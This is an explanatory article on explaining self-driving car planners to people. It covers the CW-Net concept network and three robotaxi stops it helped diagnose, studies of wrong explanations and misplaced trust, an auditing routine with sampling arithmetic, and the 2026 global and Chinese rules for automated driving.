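*AutoPreview* (2021) measured how closely participants' predictions of when an autopilot would change lanes matched the actual times. Each of the two groups had only five people, so their average scores would have had to differ by about one and a half standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant. Participants in both groups described the autopilot as aggressive, so a questionnaire about its driving style would have shown little about who could predict it better.

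For fault detection, a single accuracy figure can hide a dangerous change. Suppose an inspector watches 100 clips, and the policy is about to fail in 20 of them:

| | Failing clips flagged | Sound clips flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 10 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 74% |
| With the display | 6 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 78% |

The display made the inspector more accurate overall, but only by making them less suspicious. The inspector now misses 14 failures instead of 10.

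Many studies instead measure whether people like an explanation or feel safe with it. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), which put passengers in a virtual-reality version of CARLA, notes that even placebo explanations with no helpful information have had positive effects on people. People also don't always perform best with the explanation they prefer. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, cite an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers were safest when the car explained both how and why it was acting, but they preferred to hear only why.

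People also like explanations that mention a purpose, such as "it slowed down to let the pedestrian cross". In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), 54 people explained a car's behaviour in 14 scenarios, and 382 others rated the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to involve a purpose, the better the raters thought it was. This is a reason for caution, because people can easily invent a purpose for a car that stopped for some other reason.

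### Named concepts inside the planner

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, introduced CW-Net, short for Concept-Wrapper Network, in a preprint. *Nature* published the work in September 2026. CW-Net fits into the middle of a planner that scores candidate paths, and it works in four steps:

1. A generator proposes candidate paths.
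2. The network combines each path with its internal summary of the scene.
3. A classifier turns the result into a probability for each named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
4. The last part of the planner scores each path from these probabilities, and the highest-scoring path wins.

A wrong estimate can stop the car. In an invented example, each path's score is "good progress" minus twice "approaching stopped vehicle". The classifier gives the path that keeps going 1.0 and 0.9, so it scores 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8. The path that stops gets 0.3 and 0.1, so it scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The car stops, whether or not there is a vehicle ahead. If the classifier had given the first path 0.1 for "approaching stopped vehicle", that path would have scored 0.8 and the car would have kept going.

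Training aims to make the classifier match the concept labels while the planner as a whole still chooses the paths that the original planner would have chosen. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* puts the training set at 130 million labelled examples. Kenny and colleagues' preprint counts from 70.5 million to 423 million pairs of a scene and a path, so the figures aren't directly comparable. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's Tomov (2026) reports that driving performance differed by less than 1% in benchmarks against leading planners.

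### Three unexpected stops

The team tested CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track with a safety driver. The planner was an earlier, experimental version with known gaps, which made it a good subject for diagnosis.

In the first case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. Tomov says the planner hallucinated a stopped vehicle because of its training data.

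Removing the cone, a paired experiment on a real road surface, shows that the cone wasn't necessary for the stop. It doesn't show that the imagined vehicle caused the stop. To show that, the researchers would need to lower the "approaching stopped vehicle" value inside the network, change nothing else, and check whether the planner then chose to drive on.

In the second case, the car stopped beside parked vehicles. The researchers were using a parallel version of CW-Net, which computes the concepts on a side branch that doesn't affect the path scores. The display was therefore closer to an extra detection head, and the car would have stopped in the same place without the branch.

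The third case is the most worrying because the car's behaviour looked correct. The car consistently stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive cyclists as input. The planner's chosen path would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because a separate emergency braking system activated when it got too close.

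After seeing the display, the driver became more careful around the cyclist, before anyone had worked out the cause of the fault. This is an example of better-justified trust, though it comes from one driver on one track. In a simulator, an auditor could have found the same fault without CW-Net by deleting the cyclist and seeing that the planned path did not change.

### Is the explanation causally faithful?

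Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful" and that this provides certain guarantees. Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. But in the cyclist case the emergency system did the braking, so Tomov's claim can only be true of the planner's choice of path.

Even for the planner, the guarantee covers only the scoring, not the list of candidate paths. If the generator never proposes a path around an obstacle, the scoring stage can't choose one, and the concept values won't show why the car stayed put. Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth case because they traced the behaviour to the generator.

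A concept's value or name may also be wrong. The Rundown notes that the validation results include classification errors, so the display can show a stopped vehicle on an empty road. A wrong value is still a faithful explanation if the planner used it, and it can be very helpful to an engineer. The name can be wrong because it comes from the training labels, and the network may have learned something that only tends to occur with what they describe. For example, cars that approach a stopped vehicle usually slow down. Because the classifier also receives the candidate path, it could partly learn to recognise slowing down and report it as "approaching stopped vehicle".

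The values can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose no cyclist is near, and the value for "close to cyclist" is 0.10 on a dry road and 0.14 on a wet one. A driver would read both as low, but the scoring stage could use the difference to choose a slower path on the wet road. The second training aim encourages leakage because the network has to reproduce the old planner's choices through a limited set of numbers. The performance gap of less than 1% could mean that the concepts cover nearly everything the planner needs, or that the values also carry other information.

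Three tests could help distinguish these explanations:

- Round every concept value to 0 or 1 and count how many plans change. If many do, the fine differences matter, and a driver who sees only "high" or "low" is missing part of the explanation.
- Set one concept to its true value from the simulator and check whether the plan changes in the way its name suggests.
- Train a second copy with the labels shuffled between scenes. If it matches the original planner just as well, the planner can do without the concepts' meanings, and good driving isn't evidence for their names.

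The researchers argue mainly that text written after a decision may be unrelated to it, whereas CW-Net's concepts feed directly into the scores. This gives the main version of CW-Net, but not the parallel one, an advantage over models like Alpamayo 1.5, where Cercola and colleagues found that the written reasoning had little effect on the path.

### What participants learned from it

In the preprint's online study, 120 people rated how far they agreed with the safety driver's first, mistaken belief about each stop, such as that the cone had caused it. The explanations lowered the average rating by 1.58 standard deviations (d), a very large effect.

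This shows that the display changes people's minds, but not that it makes them better at predicting the car. The driver's first belief was wrong in every case, so a participant who had only become more sceptical would also have done well. Adding some cases in which the first belief was right would have shown whether this had happened.

The published article includes newer studies that do test prediction. The Rundown describes one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another with 99 people that compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. It reports better predictions in both, including during surprising events in the larger study, but gives no effect sizes. If each of the nine experts made predictions with and without the display, their average improvement would need to be about 0.8 standard deviations of the individual improvements to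 be statistically significant. For the 30 non-experts, about 0.4 would be enough.

The larger study used recordings of a person driving the car on public roads in Las Vegas, so the concepts on the display didn't cause the car's movements. They may have helped participants by pointing out things in the scene, such as a cyclist, which would be useful to a safety driver but would reveal little about the planner. Researchers could test this by showing a third group the same phrases with values taken from correct labels instead of from the network. If that group predicted equally well, the benefit would come from information about the street.

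According to The Rundown, the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a display for everyday use would have to avoid distracting them.

### Wrong explanations and misplaced trust

Kaufman and colleagues tested what happens when a car drives well but its explanations are wrong. They made 10- to 30-second videos in CARLA of situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or an object falling off a lorry at night. Each video had three versions with identical driving but different spoken and written explanations. The first explanation was accurate, the second described the car's action correctly but gave the wrong reason, and the third got both the action and the reason wrong.

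Each of the 232 participants rated nine situations in all three versions. The wrong explanations lowered their comfort, satisfaction and willingness to rely on the car. These explanations also lowered confidence in the car's driving ability, although the driving hadn't changed. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports the same pattern, with ratings falling as the errors increased. Even with accurate explanations, comfort and willingness to rely on the car were middling to low.

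Whether the lower confidence was a mistake depends on where the explanation comes from. If a separate language model writes it, an error may have nothing to do with the planner, and people who trust the car less are judging the wrong component. If it comes from values the planner uses, as in the main version of CW-Net, an error is a good reason to worry about the driving. The participants could not tell which kind they were hearing. They also saw each situation three times, which probably made the errors easier to notice than on a single ride.

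People can also make the opposite mistake. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believed the system anyway. They also describe studies with conflicting results, where explanations reduced over-reliance in some and increased it in others. Errors may be easier to spot in traffic than in most subjects, since anyone who drives can see when an explanation mentions a pedestrian who isn't there. A wrong explanation such as "slowing for the car ahead" would be much harder to catch when there really is a car ahead.

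There is less evidence for heatmaps than for verbal explanations. There seems to be no controlled study of whether heatmaps help people predict a driving policy's next action, and people have trouble even recognising a map of real human gaze. A good experiment would show one group plain video, a second the real heatmaps, and a third heatmaps from a different drive. If the third group became as confident as the second, the heatmaps would be acting as placebos. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct predictions would take about 350 independent judgements per group, and more if each person judges many clips.

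### An inspection routine

Until such studies exist, it's safer to use the displays to suggest explanations and to rely on experiments to test them. The following routine does that:

1. **Select the drives.** Take the drives with crashes or other infractions, then add a random sample of the rest. The cyclist case shows why the random sample is necessary, because a search for failed drives would never have picked out a car that stopped in time. Drives in which a backup system intervened also belong on the list.
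2. **Replay them.** Watch the drive first without any overlay, then with the heatmap or concept values, and note the frame where the behaviour starts.
3. **Write down a hypothesis.** It should predict something that could turn out false. "The car stops because of the cone" predicts that it will drive on when the cone is gone.
4. **Intervene.** Run a paired experiment on the suspected cause, and record the result even if it disproves the hypothesis. In the cone case it did, and the next hypothesis was the imagined vehicle.
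5. **Keep the case as a regression test.** Save the scene, the random seed and the expected behaviour, and run the test on every new version of the policy.

The regression test should switch off emergency braking in the simulator and check that the planner's own path avoids the cyclist. A test that checked only whether the car stops before the cyclist would have passed the faulty planner every time. If the fault is intermittent, the test also needs repeated runs. For a fault that appears in 30% of runs, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, but ten independent runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

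Inspecting every frame is impractical. A thousand 20-second drives, recorded at 10 frames a second, produce 200,000 frames. At five seconds per frame, inspecting them all would take 278 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour working weeks.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 drives failed. The auditor inspects all 40 and a random 60 of the other 960. Watching each drive twice takes just over an hour. Studying ten frames per drive for 30 seconds each takes 8.3 hours, and testing 20 hypotheses for an hour each takes another 20 hours. The inspection takes about 29 hours, roughly a tenth of the time.

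A sample of this size still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If three of the 60 sampled successes turn out to have succeeded for a bad reason, the best estimate is that 5% of all 960 successful drives did, or 48 drives, which is more than the number of visible failures. But the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or 10 to 134 drives. The auditor should also report failures and successes separately. The sample includes every failure but only a sixteenth of the successes, so adding them together would make failures look far more common than they are.

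### What regulators ask for

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving systems in June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the required evidence includes simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. A manufacturer that relies on simulation results must also show that its simulator meets strict credibility criteria.

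Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles after release and store safety-relevant data on board. If that data covered only speed and braking, the cyclist stop would look like a success to an investigator, who would need to know which system applied the brakes to find the problem.

The regulation brings this evidence together in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. A paired experiment could support one step of that argument, such as the claim that the planner responds to cyclists. Neither WAM nor the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) mentions a duty to explain the network's internal reasoning. Tomov expects that tools like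 CW-Net could one day be required, but Motional helped to develop CW-Net and has an interest in that outcome.

The rules' start date is unclear. WAM expected them to enter into force in about a month, while The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official as saying January 2027. The dates may differ because countries adopted the same rules under two separate agreements. Only one of these lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks, and the United States, Canada and China don't belong to it. The rules also don't cover driver-assistance systems, which a person has to supervise and where misplaced trust is an immediate danger.

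China is preparing mandatory national standards that address trust more directly. According to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, the draft is complete and awaiting approval. It adds standardised test scenarios and strengthens user training and information to prevent misuse and excessive trust. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will also set more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which can hand control back to a person, and Level 4 systems, which don't depend on a person within their permitted conditions.
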